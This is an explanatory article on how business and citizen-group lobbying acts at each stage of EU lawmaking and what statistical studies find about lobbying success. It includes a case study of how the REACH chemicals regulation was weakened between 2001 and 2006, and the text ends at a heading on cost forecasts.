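# How industry lobbying has shaped EU technology and chemicals law, and what that predicts for AI rules

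## How the EU makes a law and where lobbyists can act on it

The European Union (EU) sets common rules on chemicals, personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence for its 27 member states, and those rules also bind foreign firms that sell there. Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, amend the proposals and decide whether they become law. Lobbying is an attempt by outside organisations to change what these institutions decide. It is legal, and to a degree the EU invites it. The European Court of Auditors noted in a 2024 audit that the Treaty on European Union obliges the institutions to hold a regular dialogue with associations and civil society.

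Business interests, meaning firms and trade associations, do most of the lobbying. Citizen groups are organisations whose cause has no tie to their members' occupations, such as environmental, consumer and digital-rights groups. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the lobbying spending declared for 2025 by firms and trade associations that spend at least €1 million a year. The total was nearly €382 million, about 50% more than in 2020, according to The Brussels Times' *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026). This total doesn't show whether the lobbying succeeded.

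Officials and politicians listen to lobbyists because lobbyists have things they need. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, list information, expertise and support in election campaigns. A group can also support a challenger or generate publicity that loses an incumbent votes. Because firms decide where to invest, governments also have reason to accommodate them even without a threat. Lobbying through direct contact with decision-makers is called inside lobbying, while outside lobbying applies pressure through the press, protests and public campaigns.

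### Before there is a proposal

A law starts in one of the Commission's departments. Under the Commission's Better Regulation rules, officials normally publish a call for evidence, put a questionnaire to the public for twelve weeks and write an impact assessment, which compares the options and estimates their costs and benefits. Replies appear on a public website. A lobbyist may first try to prevent a proposal altogether. If one is coming, lobbyists can usefully supply data, because a manufacturer knows what it would cost to replace a substance and the official writing the assessment usually does not. Dür and colleagues argue that the Commission loses standing when a proposal fails, so it gauges support beforehand. A credible warning that enough governments will oppose a proposal to block it can therefore lead the Commission to narrow a draft before the public sees it.

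Anyone may answer a public consultation, but businesses and their associations send the most replies. When the European Commission consulted on Better Regulation, 122 of the 288 replies came from companies and business associations and 65 from non-governmental organisations, according to its *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026).

The Commission can also skip most of these steps, as it did with Omnibus I. An omnibus is one proposal that amends several existing EU laws, and the Commission has used this form since 2025 to reduce regulatory burdens. Omnibus I, presented on 26 February 2025, cut back two laws that make large companies report on sustainability and look for human-rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. The Commission called the matter urgent, made no impact assessment, and held a closed roundtable instead of a public consultation. *By invitation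 only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for the campaign group Transparency International EU, found that at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations listed as participants represented business, while 13 called themselves non-governmental organisations.

The Commission's other departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) found that the shortcuts in this file and two others together amounted to maladministration. The Commission maintained that it had objective reasons to hurry. It also rejected Transparency International's criticism (Verstl, *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*, 2026). It defends the omnibus programme as a whole on grounds of cost, and expects the 2025 packages to save businesses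 and administrations at least €15 billion a year.

In April 2026 the Commission changed its rules for urgent proposals. These should now get a call for evidence and, where feasible, an impact assessment, but the Commissioner responsible for better regulation may waive both in exceptional circumstances. The Commission accepts "political context" as a ground for urgency. It expects more proposals than before to come with an assessment. The legal scholar Alberto Alemanno objected in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the label the Commission gives its own proposal now determines how much scrutiny it receives. A new handbook has since put the reform into practice. The environmental law group ClientEarth accused the Commission of embedding corporate influence in its rulebook, in a statement relayed by Penfrat (2026).

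When officials do write an impact assessment, they send it to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality controller. According to the European Commission, the Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations or negative, and a department that receives a negative opinion must revise the assessment and resubmit it. The impact assessment on disclosure rules for sustainable finance needed a second opinion, which was positive with reservations (Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation*). A lobbyist who can cast doubt on a cost estimate may therefore be able to delay a proposal. The Board judges evidence but has no vote on policy. It also cannot rule on whether a proposal is really urgent, which Alemanno considers a fundamental gap.

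The Commissioners, one from each member state, then adopt the proposal together. The text becomes public only then, unless someone leaks it earlier. Before adoption, lobbyists who have failed to persuade the drafting department can still try another department or a Commissioner's personal staff. Kergueno and colleagues found that Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner in charge of simplification, disclosed 12 meetings with lobbyists in the three months before Omnibus I came out, eight of them on simplification.

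### Parliament and the Council

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council have an equal say. In Parliament, a committee handles the proposal and appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to follow the work. Members table amendments, the committee votes, and then the full Parliament votes in plenary. Nearly all of this happens in public. A member with few staff and hundreds of amendments to read benefits from a lobbyist who brings finished wording and a justification for it. Lobbyists can also bring up a factory in the member's region, and citizen groups can threaten bad press.

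The European Commission complains that neither Parliament nor the Council assesses the effects of its own substantial amendments. Parliament used to assess some of them, but the Council never has. As a result, a trade association's estimate may be the only figure available for what an amendment would cost.

The Council is less open. National officials go through the text in working parties, usually chaired by the country that holds the six-month rotating presidency. Ambassadors and then ministers settle what remains. The ministers vote in public, but the working parties meet behind closed doors. Adoption normally takes a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Lobbyists do much of their Council work in national capitals, where a firm can talk to its own economics ministry about jobs and investment. A firm that wants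 to block a law can do so with the support of four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population.

### The trilogue and the final votes

Parliament and the Council can pass a text back and forth through three readings, but they nearly always settle it earlier in trilogues, a series of closed meetings in which negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree the text of a law. According to Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), 89% of laws were adopted at first reading in the 2014–2019 term and 86% in the next. Laws adopted at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022 took 13 months on average, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing (2024).

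Parliament's negotiating team includes the rapporteur and the shadow rapporteurs of the groups that want to take part. Early teams had no duty to report back to their committee. Both sides' opening positions are public, but the compromises between them are mostly hidden until there is a deal, which also makes influence at this stage hard to study. Lobbyists benefit most from access at this stage. A lobbyist who learns which paragraph is stuck can offer wording that both sides might accept, or warn a friendly government in time for it to hold out. Outsiders who hear of a compromise only after the deal can do little, because Parliament and the Council then vote on the agreed text and rarely reopen it.

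Parliament's negotiators have their own reason to settle early. At second reading, Parliament can amend the Council's position only with a majority of all its members, including those absent, according to the European Parliament. At third reading, each side can only approve or reject a joint text, not amend it, as EU Monitor's *Ordinary legislative procedure (COD)* explains. If the institutions never agree, the proposed law fails and the existing rules, called the reversion point, stay in force. A group that prefers the existing rules can therefore keep them by helping the talks collapse.

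### Where Parliament has less power

Some subjects, including much of tax law, fall under the consultation procedure, in which Parliament gives an opinion and the Council decides. Under the consent procedure, which applies to many international agreements, Parliament can approve or reject a text but cannot amend it.

These differences change who is worth lobbying. Dür and colleagues studied proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business did better when Parliament was only consulted, while citizen groups did better when it was a co-legislator. They argue that consultation leaves fewer people to persuade, and that those people sit in executive bodies, which business knows well. Citizen groups, in their account, rely on elected members, who care about public support. The two procedures also cover different subjects, which may explain part of the gap.

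### After adoption

Many EU laws leave details to be settled later through implementing or delegated acts. The Commission drafts implementing acts and a committee of member-state officials votes on them, a procedure called comitology. Parliament can object to these acts but cannot veto them. Delegated acts, which supplement or amend minor parts of a law, need no committee vote, but either Parliament or the Council can block them. The Commission publishes many drafts for comment but does not normally reveal how each government voted in committee. Disputes at this stage tend to be about thresholds or test methods, so firms with laboratory results have more to offer than groups that can show only public support.

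The Commission may also fail to adopt a measure. It gave lower priority to about 30% of the delegated and implementing acts it had planned for 2026. A firm that would have had to comply with an act benefits at least as much if the Commission never adopts it as if it adopts a mild version.

In guidance, which is less formal, the Commission or an EU agency explains how it reads the law, often after asking the affected companies for comments. Courts can disagree with that reading, but most firms and regulators base their plans on it, so a favourable example in a guidance document is worth lobbying for.

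A harmonised standard is a technical standard written by a European standards body, usually at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a product that follows the standard complies with the law. Committees of experts draft these standards, and many of the experts work for companies that will apply them. Such a company may not need to lobby the drafters, because its own engineer may be one of them. Citizen groups can take part, but few can pay a specialist to attend meetings for years.

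Enforcement is the last stage and has no fixed end. National authorities enforce most EU law, and the Commission enforces some of it directly. The Commission can also bring infringement proceedings against a government that fails to apply the rules, though Alemanno notes that such actions have declined over the past two decades. A company under investigation can offer documents or a change in its conduct, or threaten years of litigation. Published decisions seldom describe the conversations that led to them.

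### Success, influence and luck

Omnibus I became law in February 2026. It made both sustainability laws apply to fewer companies and removed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. Kergueno and colleagues report that ExxonMobil later described the supply-chain law as "modified because of our advocacy".

That claim conflates lobbying success with influence. Lobbying success is how far a legal outcome moves towards what a lobbying group wanted, whatever caused the move. Influence is the part of that success caused by the group's own actions or characteristics. ExxonMobil had success because the law moved towards what it wanted, but its influence is harder to establish. The company met Dombrovskis on 5 February 2025. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had already announced the omnibus the previous November, and other firms were asking for similar cuts. The meeting may have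 changed the details or had no effect.

A group can also get its way by luck. Dür and colleagues describe a dispute over noise limits for car tyres. Tyre and car makers wanted no reduction, environmental groups wanted a strict limit, and the final rule was about three-quarters of the way from the industry's position to the environmental groups'. But the Commission and Parliament had also wanted quieter tyres. If they would have agreed on the same limits without any contact from environmental groups, those groups got most of what they wanted without influencing the rule.

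Nobody can rerun the negotiation to test whether a group succeeded by luck. Dür and colleagues reply that luck alone would not produce a statistical link between a group's type and its success. That is true of random luck. But if citizen groups regularly want what the Commission already wants, they will regularly be lucky, and the link will appear anyway.

### What the Transparency Register and the meeting lists record

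Most figures on EU lobbying come from the Transparency Register, a public database that Parliament and the Commission set up in 2011 and the Council joined in 2021. It has more than 17,000 entries. In these, organisations describe themselves and report the laws they track, their lobbying staff and either their spending or their funding, depending on the category they choose.

Registration is voluntary, although some meetings and access passes depend on it. The register's staff can remove an organisation but cannot fine it, whereas Germany can impose fines of up to €50,000 for intentional breaches of its lobbying law. The European Court of Auditors found that an average of 990 registrants a year lost their entry between 2019 and 2022, nearly all after routine checks or missed updates. Only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation. The auditors also noted that the Ombudsman had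 criticised the register's secretariat for failing to investigate in a meaningful way. Disclosure is also incomplete in the category for non-governmental organisations, where about a third of registrants (1,207 of 3,529) did not have to disclose who funded them because they had declared that they represented only their own or their members' interests.

Meeting lists are a separate source of information on lobbying. Since November 2023, Members of Parliament and their assistants have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists. The Commission's duty used to cover only Commissioners, their staff and directors-general, but now also covers managers. The Council has no general duty to publish meetings, though member states publish their ambassadors' meetings around the time of their presidency. No institution's list includes unscheduled calls, emails or chance encounters. At the time of the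 audit, the Commission's definition of a meeting also excluded contacts within an administrative procedure, which can include the handling of a company's own case.

A further exception covers meetings at which the Commission has asked for facts or expertise. The Omnibus I roundtable stayed off the lists for that reason, and Transparency International EU obtained the participants' names 17 months later through a formal request for documents. Kergueno and colleagues used the names to show that the participating organisations made up 0.5% of the register but accounted for more than a tenth of the Commission's published lobby meetings since December 2024. Such a count is good evidence of who gets access, but it cannot show whether anyone at those meetings changed an official's mind.

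The EU may require anyone who lobbies on behalf of a non-EU government to register. The Council agreed its position on such a law on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). It must now negotiate the law with Parliament. The law would not cover foreign companies that lobby on their own behalf.

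## What statistical studies of lobbying success find

Political scientists measure lobbying success by taking a large number of proposals and comparing what each group wanted with the final law. This method, called preference attainment, does not measure influence. None of the best-known EU studies found that business interests did better overall than citizen groups, but they disagree on whether business did worse or about equally well.

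Researchers turned to success partly because influence is hard to measure. Dür (2008), in a note on methodology, repeated a complaint from 1955 that influence has no obvious unit of measurement, and observed that few studies had tried to measure it. Comparing what lobbyists wanted with the outcome is more practical. Klüver (2012) pointed out in *Die Macht der Informationen* that this method works for large numbers of cases and detects success through any channel. However, it can't identify which channel worked.

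### Scoring 112 disputes

Dür and colleagues began with a random sample of 125 proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. To exclude purely procedural proposals, they sampled almost only from those that at least two of five newspapers had mentioned. They then dropped 55, in some cases because nobody had lobbied and in others because they couldn't find the responsible official or the official refused to talk. They held 95 interviews with Commission officials who had worked on the remaining 70.

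Each official named up to three issues on which lobbyists had disagreed. This produced 112 issues and 1,043 non-state advocates, 63% of them business interests. (Some organisations lobbied on several issues, so there were only 461 different ones.) For each issue, the official put the two most opposed lobbyists at the ends of a line running from 0 to 100. The official then placed the other lobbyists, the Commission, Parliament and the Council on the line, and finally marked the outcome and the reversion point. Dür and colleagues scored every lobbyist with one formula:

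success = |ideal point − reversion point| − |ideal point − outcome|

The ideal point is the result the group would have liked best. The first distance is how far the outcome would have been from that point if the talks had failed, and the second is how far the actual outcome was from it. A positive score means that the law moved towards the group's ideal point.

In the dispute over tyre noise, the manufacturers' ideal point and the reversion point were both 0. Environmental groups, at 100, wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres. The official placed the final limits, which ranged from 70 to 74 decibels depending on tyre width, at 75.

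- Manufacturers: |0 − 0| − |0 − 75| = −75
- Environmental groups: |100 − 0| − |100 − 75| = +75

Dür and colleagues chose not to measure success only by the distance between what a group wanted and what it got, because that leaves out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose one group wants 20, another wants 50 and the law ends up at 35. Both are 15 points from their goal. But if the reversion point was 20, the law left the first group 15 points further from its goal than it would otherwise have been, and the second 15 points closer.

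The scores depend on the memory and judgement of officials, who were describing their own department's proposals. As a check, coders read what groups had written in consultations on about half of the proposals and compared 251 positions with the officials' placings. The two agreed closely (0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), which is good evidence that the officials knew what the groups wanted. The check didn't cover where the officials placed the outcome and the reversion point, which matter just as much to the score.

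### Who gained and when

Dür and colleagues counted a group as a winner if it gained more than five points and as a loser if it lost more than five. By that count 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business interests won and 44% lost. The average scores were:

| | Business interests | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.82 | 25.16 |
| High conflict among groups | −8.65 | 28.13 |
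| Low conflict among groups | 9.57 | 15.76 |
| Parliament as co-legislator | −2.64 | 30.78 |
| Parliament mainly just consulted | 23.59 | 14.05 |

Dür and colleagues' explanation is that the Commission has an interest in proposing laws, because new laws extend its powers and justify its budget. By 2008 it had mostly finished removing trade barriers between member states, a project business had supported. Much of what remained to propose was regulation to protect consumers, workers or the environment. On a scale where 0 is the outcome if no new law passes, the typical issue in the sample had business at 27, the Council at 38, the Commission at 70, Parliament at 90 and citizen groups at 100. The typical outcome was 50. Business was therefore mostly defending existing rules against the Commission and Parliament, which wanted stricter ones.

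Business did better on issues with less conflict. Dür and colleagues measured conflict by how widely lobbyists' positions were spread, and when the spread was small, they found no difference in success between business and citizen groups. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, business gained an average of 7.74 points.

The figure for consultation needs more caution, because the evidence supports the direction of the procedure's effect better than its size. The paper lists 89 issues under the ordinary procedure and 33 under other procedures, a total of 122, not 112. The two business averages, −2.64 and 23.59, also fit the overall average of −1.82 only if about 3% of the business scores came from issues under other procedures. In the statistical models, business as a whole did relatively worse when Parliament was a co-legislator, but the difference for individual firms was too uncertain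 to support a conclusion.

Press coverage of a proposal had no measurable effect on lobbying success, but this is a weak test of salience because the sample contained few proposals that the press had ignored. Technical knowledge doesn't explain the gap either, since officials rated the typical business lobbyist and the typical citizen group equally, at four out of five. But those ratings covered only how well each group understood the proposal, so they don't show whether companies held cost figures that nobody else could check.

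Dür and colleagues found that business scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups, even after controlling for knowledge, press coverage, the number of allies and distance from the Commission's position. The gap appeared for both firms and trade associations, and it appeared whether business was united or divided on an issue.

### Four laws in Parliament

In *The Influence of Interest Groups in the European Parliament*, Rasmussen (2012) came to a different view of business unity. She followed four laws through Parliament and interviewed 144 members, officials and lobbyists. Four laws are far too few for statistics, but following each text from draft to vote shows influence more directly than a score can.

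On carbon dioxide limits for vans, the car industry was largely united and the questions were technical. Parliament weakened the Commission's proposal, and the industry influenced the text more than environmental groups did. On working hours for self-employed lorry and bus drivers, business was split. The International Road Transport Union, which represents transport companies, had Italian, Spanish and Portuguese members who favoured regulation. It started lobbying Parliament after the responsible committee had finished its work, while trade unions had lobbied from early on without competition.

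Employers were united in the dispute over maternity leave but still lost in Parliament. They opposed even the 18 weeks that the Commission had proposed, and Parliament voted for at least 20 weeks on full pay. Parliament's women's rights committee, which was in charge, had little experience as a co-legislator and did not try to moderate its demands to suit the Council. The employers then won in the Council, so a study that looked only at Parliament's vote would have wrongly counted them as losers.

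Rasmussen concluded that business does best in Parliament when it is united, the subject is technical and the committee in charge is used to negotiating with the Council. She also found that business lobbyists far outnumbered those from unions and citizen groups. Parliament's reputation for favouring citizen groups is therefore more accurate for some committees and subjects than for others. Her finding on unity is compatible with the statistics. Dür and colleagues found serious division within business on only 16 of the 98 issues on which business lobbied, so division can explain particular defeats but not why business did worse on average.

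### Coalitions and the size of each side

The political scientist Heike Klüver used a larger sample and found no difference in success between types of group. She studied 56 proposals from 2000 to 2008 and the 2,696 associations and companies that had answered Commission consultations on them. She used a computer program called Wordfish to estimate, from how often each text used particular words, where the groups' submissions, the Commission's preliminary draft, its official proposal and the final law fell on a single scale. For the 42 proposals that had become law by the end of 2010, she could also study the negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

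Klüver counted a group as successful if the text ended up closer to its position than the preliminary draft had been. She treated groups on the same side of that draft as a coalition, even if they had never spoken to each other. She measured how much information each coalition supplied by adding up the words in its members' submissions. When a coalition's share of the words rose from 25% to 50%, its members' chance of success rose by about 13 percentage points at the drafting stage and 10 points during the negotiations. A group's success did not depend on the length of its own submission or on whether it was a company, an association representing one section of society or an organisation devoted to a cause.

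Word counts are a crude measure of information, and a side with more members will usually write more words. *The contextual nature of lobbying* (Klüver 2011) had used the same groups and proposals and found that success depended on the relative size of the coalitions and on salience. In the 2012 analysis, salience, measured by the number of submissions, had no significant effect. The evidence that larger coalitions do better is therefore stronger than the evidence that salience matters. *Lobbying in the European Union* (Klüver 2013) added citizen support and economic power to the list of things a coalition as a whole can offer.

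The program placed most groups correctly. When 347 groups named their allies and opponents in a survey, about 80% of those named were on the expected side. A bigger problem is that allies nearly always succeed or fail together under this yes-or-no measure, so the 2,696 groups amount to closer to 56 separate contests. Klüver considered analysing whole coalitions instead, but decided that this would lose information about individual groups. She also left out REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, because analysing its more than 6,000 submissions would have taken more work than all the other proposals combined.

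Mahoney (2007), in *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union*, likewise found that the issue mattered more than the political system. She interviewed 149 lobbyists in Washington and Brussels about a random sample of 47 issues. In the United States, outcomes tended to be winner-take-all and to favour wealthier business interests, which she linked to direct elections combined with private campaign money. EU outcomes were more often compromises that gave more lobbyists part of what they wanted. Her data are better suited to this broad contrast than to ranking business and citizen groups in Brussels, because they cover only about three lobbyists per issue, split between two political systems.

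### Why the same law can have different winners

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring from different starting points. Dür and colleagues start from the reversion point, while Klüver starts from the Commission's preliminary draft. In Dür and colleagues' study, the typical positions were 27 for business, 100 for citizen groups and 70 for the Commission, with an outcome of 50. That outcome is 4 points closer to business than the reversion point of 0 is, and 50 points closer to citizen groups. If the Commission's preliminary draft had also stood at 70, the final text would have moved 20 points towards business and 20 points away from citizen groups, so by Klüver's measure business would have succeeded and citizen groups failed.

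Both answers are correct. The first compares the new law with no new law, and the second compares it with what the Commission originally planned. A company deciding whether its lobbying is worth the money would probably care more about the second, while someone who wants to know whether regulation is getting stricter would care about the first.

The formula also gives the two sides different ranges of possible scores. In the 2015 study, 36% of the business lobbyists wanted exactly the reversion point, so the best score they could get was 0. A citizen group that wants 100 when the reversion point is 0 can't score below 0. If the negotiators had weakened the tyre rule to 10, the environmental groups would have scored +10 and counted as winners, while the manufacturers would have counted as losers even though they had blocked nine-tenths of the change.

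Dür and colleagues reply that their findings hold when they drop every group whose preferred outcome was the reversion point. On a second score, which gives more credit for ending up close to the outcome, business still did significantly worse, but the gap was only about half as large relative to the spread of scores. The finding that business does worse is therefore fairly robust, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how success is scored.

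Studies also define types of groups differently. Klüver's category for associations that represent a section of society can include both trade unions and trade associations, whereas Dür and colleagues keep unions separate from business. In *Unpacking Mixed Evidence of Organized Interest Success in EU Policy-Making*, Albareda and Braun suggest looking beyond a group's label to what it can do and how it behaves. In a related field, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 articles, mostly on why groups join forces, in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (2025). They found mixed results and noted that social scientists have difficulty combining findings based on such different methods.

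### What the 2015 sample leaves out

A study of proposals leaves out the ones that business prevented. This early stage matters because, as Mahoney said in University of Virginia's *Politico quotes Professor Mahoney on EU Lobbying*, "When the Commission proposes a policy, it almost always becomes law." Of the 125 proposals that the Commission made under the ordinary procedure or its predecessor in 2008, only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn when Dür and colleagues counted. They concede that if business strongly influences what the Commission proposes, they measured only the conflict over the proposals that remained. But they reply that many of the proposals in the sample were the opposite of what business wanted, which would be odd if business controlled the agenda.

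That reply shows that business doesn't control the whole agenda. It can't show how many proposals business stopped, or how much stricter the surviving ones would otherwise have been. In *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, Stevens addressed this gap by interviewing 37 Commission officials and 148 lobbyists about 56 issues. He compared what groups had wanted on or off the agenda with what happened, and asked the groups how influential they thought they had been. The comparison is better evidence, because groups may overrate their own influence.

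Stevens found citizen groups more influential than business at this stage, but only when they attracted media attention. Business lost influence when its lobbying became public. He argues that the Commission wants to know what the public cares about when it decides what to act on, and citizen groups can tell it. Technical expertise becomes more useful later, when officials work out the details.

The newspaper filter removed most of the proposals that were little known outside Brussels, which are the cases where the theory of Dür and colleagues implies that business does best. They added six proposals without the filter, too few to test that implication. The sample also contains only proposed laws, not the implementing measures, standards and guidance that follow. The average score of −1.82 therefore probably understates how well business does across all EU rule-making.

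The positions that groups state may also differ from what they would accept. A lobbyist who commented on a summary by Dür and colleagues objected that businesses treat lobbying as a negotiation and ask for more than they expect. They may be content with a small concession worth millions of euros, and they have no reason to boast about it. Under the formula, exaggerating lowers the score of a group that wants less change than the outcome brings, but not the score of a group that wants more. Suppose the reversion point is 0 and the outcome is 50. A firm that wants 30 but asks for 0 scores −50 instead of +10, while a citizen group that wants 70 scores +50 even if it asks for 100. Klüver thought it plausible that groups don't systematically exaggerate, but neither she nor Dür and colleagues could observe what the groups would privately have accepted.

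Another reader asked whether some of the citizen groups were fronts for business. One of the researchers answered that they had found a small number, all connected with the extractive industries, and had reclassified them. In two cases the policymakers hadn't known who the members were.

A group may also succeed because the EU institutions already hold similar positions. In the 2015 models, each point of distance from the Commission's position was associated with about 0.84 points less success. Dür and colleagues controlled for this distance, and in one model also for distance from Parliament and the Council, and business still scored 19 points lower. This does not fully answer the objection about luck. If the reversion point is 0 and the Commission is at 70, a business at 40 and a citizen group at 100 are equally far from the Commission. With an outcome of 50, the business scores 30 and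 the citizen group scores 50, although the law is much closer to what the business wanted. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect where the groups stood at the start rather than anything they did.

In *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union* (2019), Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen argue that business is no more influential than other interests, a more modest claim than their earlier article's finding that it was less successful. The book adds three case studies and puts more weight on public institutions, which can help or obstruct a lobbyist, and on whether those institutions need the information the lobbyist can supply.

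Finally, the sample predates the EU's current programme of cutting regulation, and Dür and colleagues' explanation for their result depends on a Commission that wants more rules. They argue that whoever wants change has the advantage, because the Commission proposes only what it expects to pass. When the Commission proposes to cut rules, business should have that advantage, and the formula would record it as a gain. Stevens also warns that business may regain the advantage while deregulation is a priority.

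### Money and public opinion

Recent studies have paid more attention to a group's money and public support than to whether it is a business. De Bruycker and Colli (2023), in *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, examined six climate issues using surveys of lobbyists, 737 statements in the media and EU opinion polls. Groups with more money were more likely to get what they wanted, and so were groups whose position matched public opinion. De Bruycker and Colli consider the contrast between business and environmental groups misleading in climate policy, since firms often lobby against each other. Earlier research on the EU's 2030 climate targets had found that oil and gas producers resisted stricter targets while renewable-energy associations supported them.

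Six issues are a small basis for a general rule. *The people versus the money* (2023) covers 41 issues on which pollsters had polled the public, and uses survey answers from 183 lobbyists. It found that richer groups were generally more influential, but only when a majority of the public agreed with them. That could help explain why earlier researchers found so little effect of resources. Dür and colleagues had staff numbers for about half of their groups and found that these did not predict success, but they had not looked at whether the public agreed with each group.

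None of these newer studies repeats the 2015 design on new laws, so the 20-point gap remains a finding about 2008 to 2010. The condition about public opinion is also limited, because it comes from issues prominent enough to be polled, and pollsters seldom ask about test methods or reporting thresholds. When most people have no opinion on an issue, there is no majority to hold back a well-funded group.

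## The REACH chemicals regulation, 2001–2006

REACH (Registration, Evaluation and Authorisation of Chemicals) is the chemicals law that Klüver left out of her sample. The Commission announced the plan in February 2001 in a White Paper, a policy paper that precedes a formal proposal. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation in December 2006. Some commissioners called the campaign against REACH the largest lobbying effort in the EU's modern history, according to The Irish Times' *Watering down of EU regulations on chemicals proves power of lobbyists*. The campaign didn't stop REACH, but the final law requires much less testing than the White Paper proposed.

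### From proving harm to supplying data

Before REACH, companies had to test chemicals introduced since 1981 and notify the authorities of them. They had to do very little about the roughly 100,000 older ones, which made up about 99% of the market. To restrict an older chemical they suspected was harmful, the authorities had to test it themselves or pay for the tests, and then prove the risk in a detailed assessment. *Better regulation by new governance hybrids* (Hey, Jacob and Volkery, 2006) reports that they had fully assessed only a few hundred. Germany's environmental advisers estimated that at this speed, assessments of the 4,000 most worrying substances would still be incomplete in the year 3000. The rules also gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals, since a safer new one came with testing costs.

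Under REACH, companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and provide data on its properties and uses before they may sell it. Larger quantities require more data. The Commission expected about 30,000 registrations. Authorities then evaluate some substances, mainly those sold in large amounts or with dangerous properties. Companies need an authorisation for each use of a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer or builds up in living things.

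Hey and colleagues saw a flaw in letting producers assess the risks of their own substances. A producer that reports a serious risk invites the authorities to intervene, so it has a reason to play the risk down. The German government tried to counter this by adding a quality check on registrations, but had failed by the time Hey and colleagues wrote.

### How the main provisions changed

Two Commission departments wrote the White Paper together. The enterprise department won lighter rules for new substances and a system that considered people's exposure to a chemical as well as its hazards. The environment department won registration of old substances. Accounts differ on substitution, a duty to replace a hazardous substance when a safer one exists. Hey and colleagues write that the environment department gave up this demand early, while Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bulldozing REACH* (2005)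 presents it as part of the White Paper. The Council and Parliament both responded to the White Paper in 2001 by asking for stricter rules.

In May 2003 the Commission published a draft and invited comments online. Hey and colleagues report that most of the 6,400 replies came from workers whose companies and unions had encouraged them to write in about their jobs. In September, Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder jointly wrote to the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, asking for changes.

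The formal proposal followed on 29 October and was much less demanding. It exempted polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, from registration. It also relaxed the rules on chemicals in finished goods and required simpler data than the White Paper had suggested. The Commission dropped a general duty of care, which would have required companies to make and use chemicals safely whether or not a more specific rule applied. Producers could keep selling a substance of very high concern if they showed "adequate control" of the risk, even where a safer alternative existed.

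Parliament didn't vote on the proposal before the June 2004 elections. According to Hey and colleagues, the committees closer to industry hoped that the next Parliament would be friendlier. In summer 2005 members delayed again to wait for the German election. That September the British presidency of the Council offered to give up key requirements for substances sold in small amounts, because it wanted a deal before a new German government could change course. The Commission's enterprise department had officially defended the joint proposal for years, but it now sided with industry.

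In November 2005 the socialist rapporteur, Guido Sacconi, agreed on a compromise with the conservative Hartmut Nassauer, who handled the proposal for the internal market committee. The compromise sharply reduced the registration requirements, and a large majority of Parliament voted for it. The Irish Times reported that, after the changes of late 2005, rigorous testing would cover about 12,000 substances instead of 30,000. Parliament also voted narrowly to make authorisation stricter.

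Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 30 November 2006, after what *The Structure of Conflict over EU Chemicals Policy* (Lindgren and Persson, 2008) calls "marathon talks". The deal kept the lighter data requirements but made the law stricter on substitution than the 2003 proposal. Companies that apply for an authorisation must look for alternatives and submit a plan to switch if a suitable one exists. For substances that persist and build up in the environment, they can't obtain an authorisation by showing that the risks are adequately controlled.

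| Provision | White Paper and May 2003 draft | October 2003 proposal | 2005 votes and 2006 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration data | Required from 1 tonne a year, with more data for larger amounts | Weakened: more basic data | Weakened: 1-tonne threshold kept, but limited data for most old substances below 10 tonnes |
| Polymers | Covered by the draft | Weakened: exempt from registration | Exemption kept |
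| Substitution | Accounts differ | Weak: adequate control is enough | Strengthened: plan to switch where a suitable alternative exists |
| Duty of care | General duty in the draft | Weakened: general duty dropped | Kept only as a guiding principle |

The Commission later planned to bring some polymers under registration in a revision of REACH, which it postponed several times.

### The industry's case for the changes

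Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, argued that the original plan would overwhelm companies and authorities with paperwork about substances that posed little risk. Its director-general, Alain Perroy, told members of Parliament in 2001 that the EU already had comprehensive chemicals laws and that there was little direct evidence of widespread harm from man-made chemicals. The employers' confederation UNICE said that industry accepted the aims of REACH and wanted to make it cheaper and "more workable". By 2005 both groups were asking for "risk-based prioritisation", which would base the duty to register a substance on the risk it posed in use, not on its hazardous properties.

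Part of this case was sound. The old system had failed because the authorities were overloaded, and 30,000 registrations could have overloaded them again. Some changes also cut costs without reducing protection. Britain and Hungary proposed that all producers of a substance register it together, an idea known as "one substance, one registration". By some estimates this would save up to 30% of registration costs, and it appealed to governments on both sides of the debate.

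The case for cutting the data required on substances sold in small amounts is weaker. Registration was meant to identify dangerous substances, and nobody can rank untested substances by risk without at least some of that data. Stefan Scheuer of the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, objected that the industry's plan would bring back a system in which the authorities had to prove that a chemical was harmful.

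### Forecasts of cost and job losses

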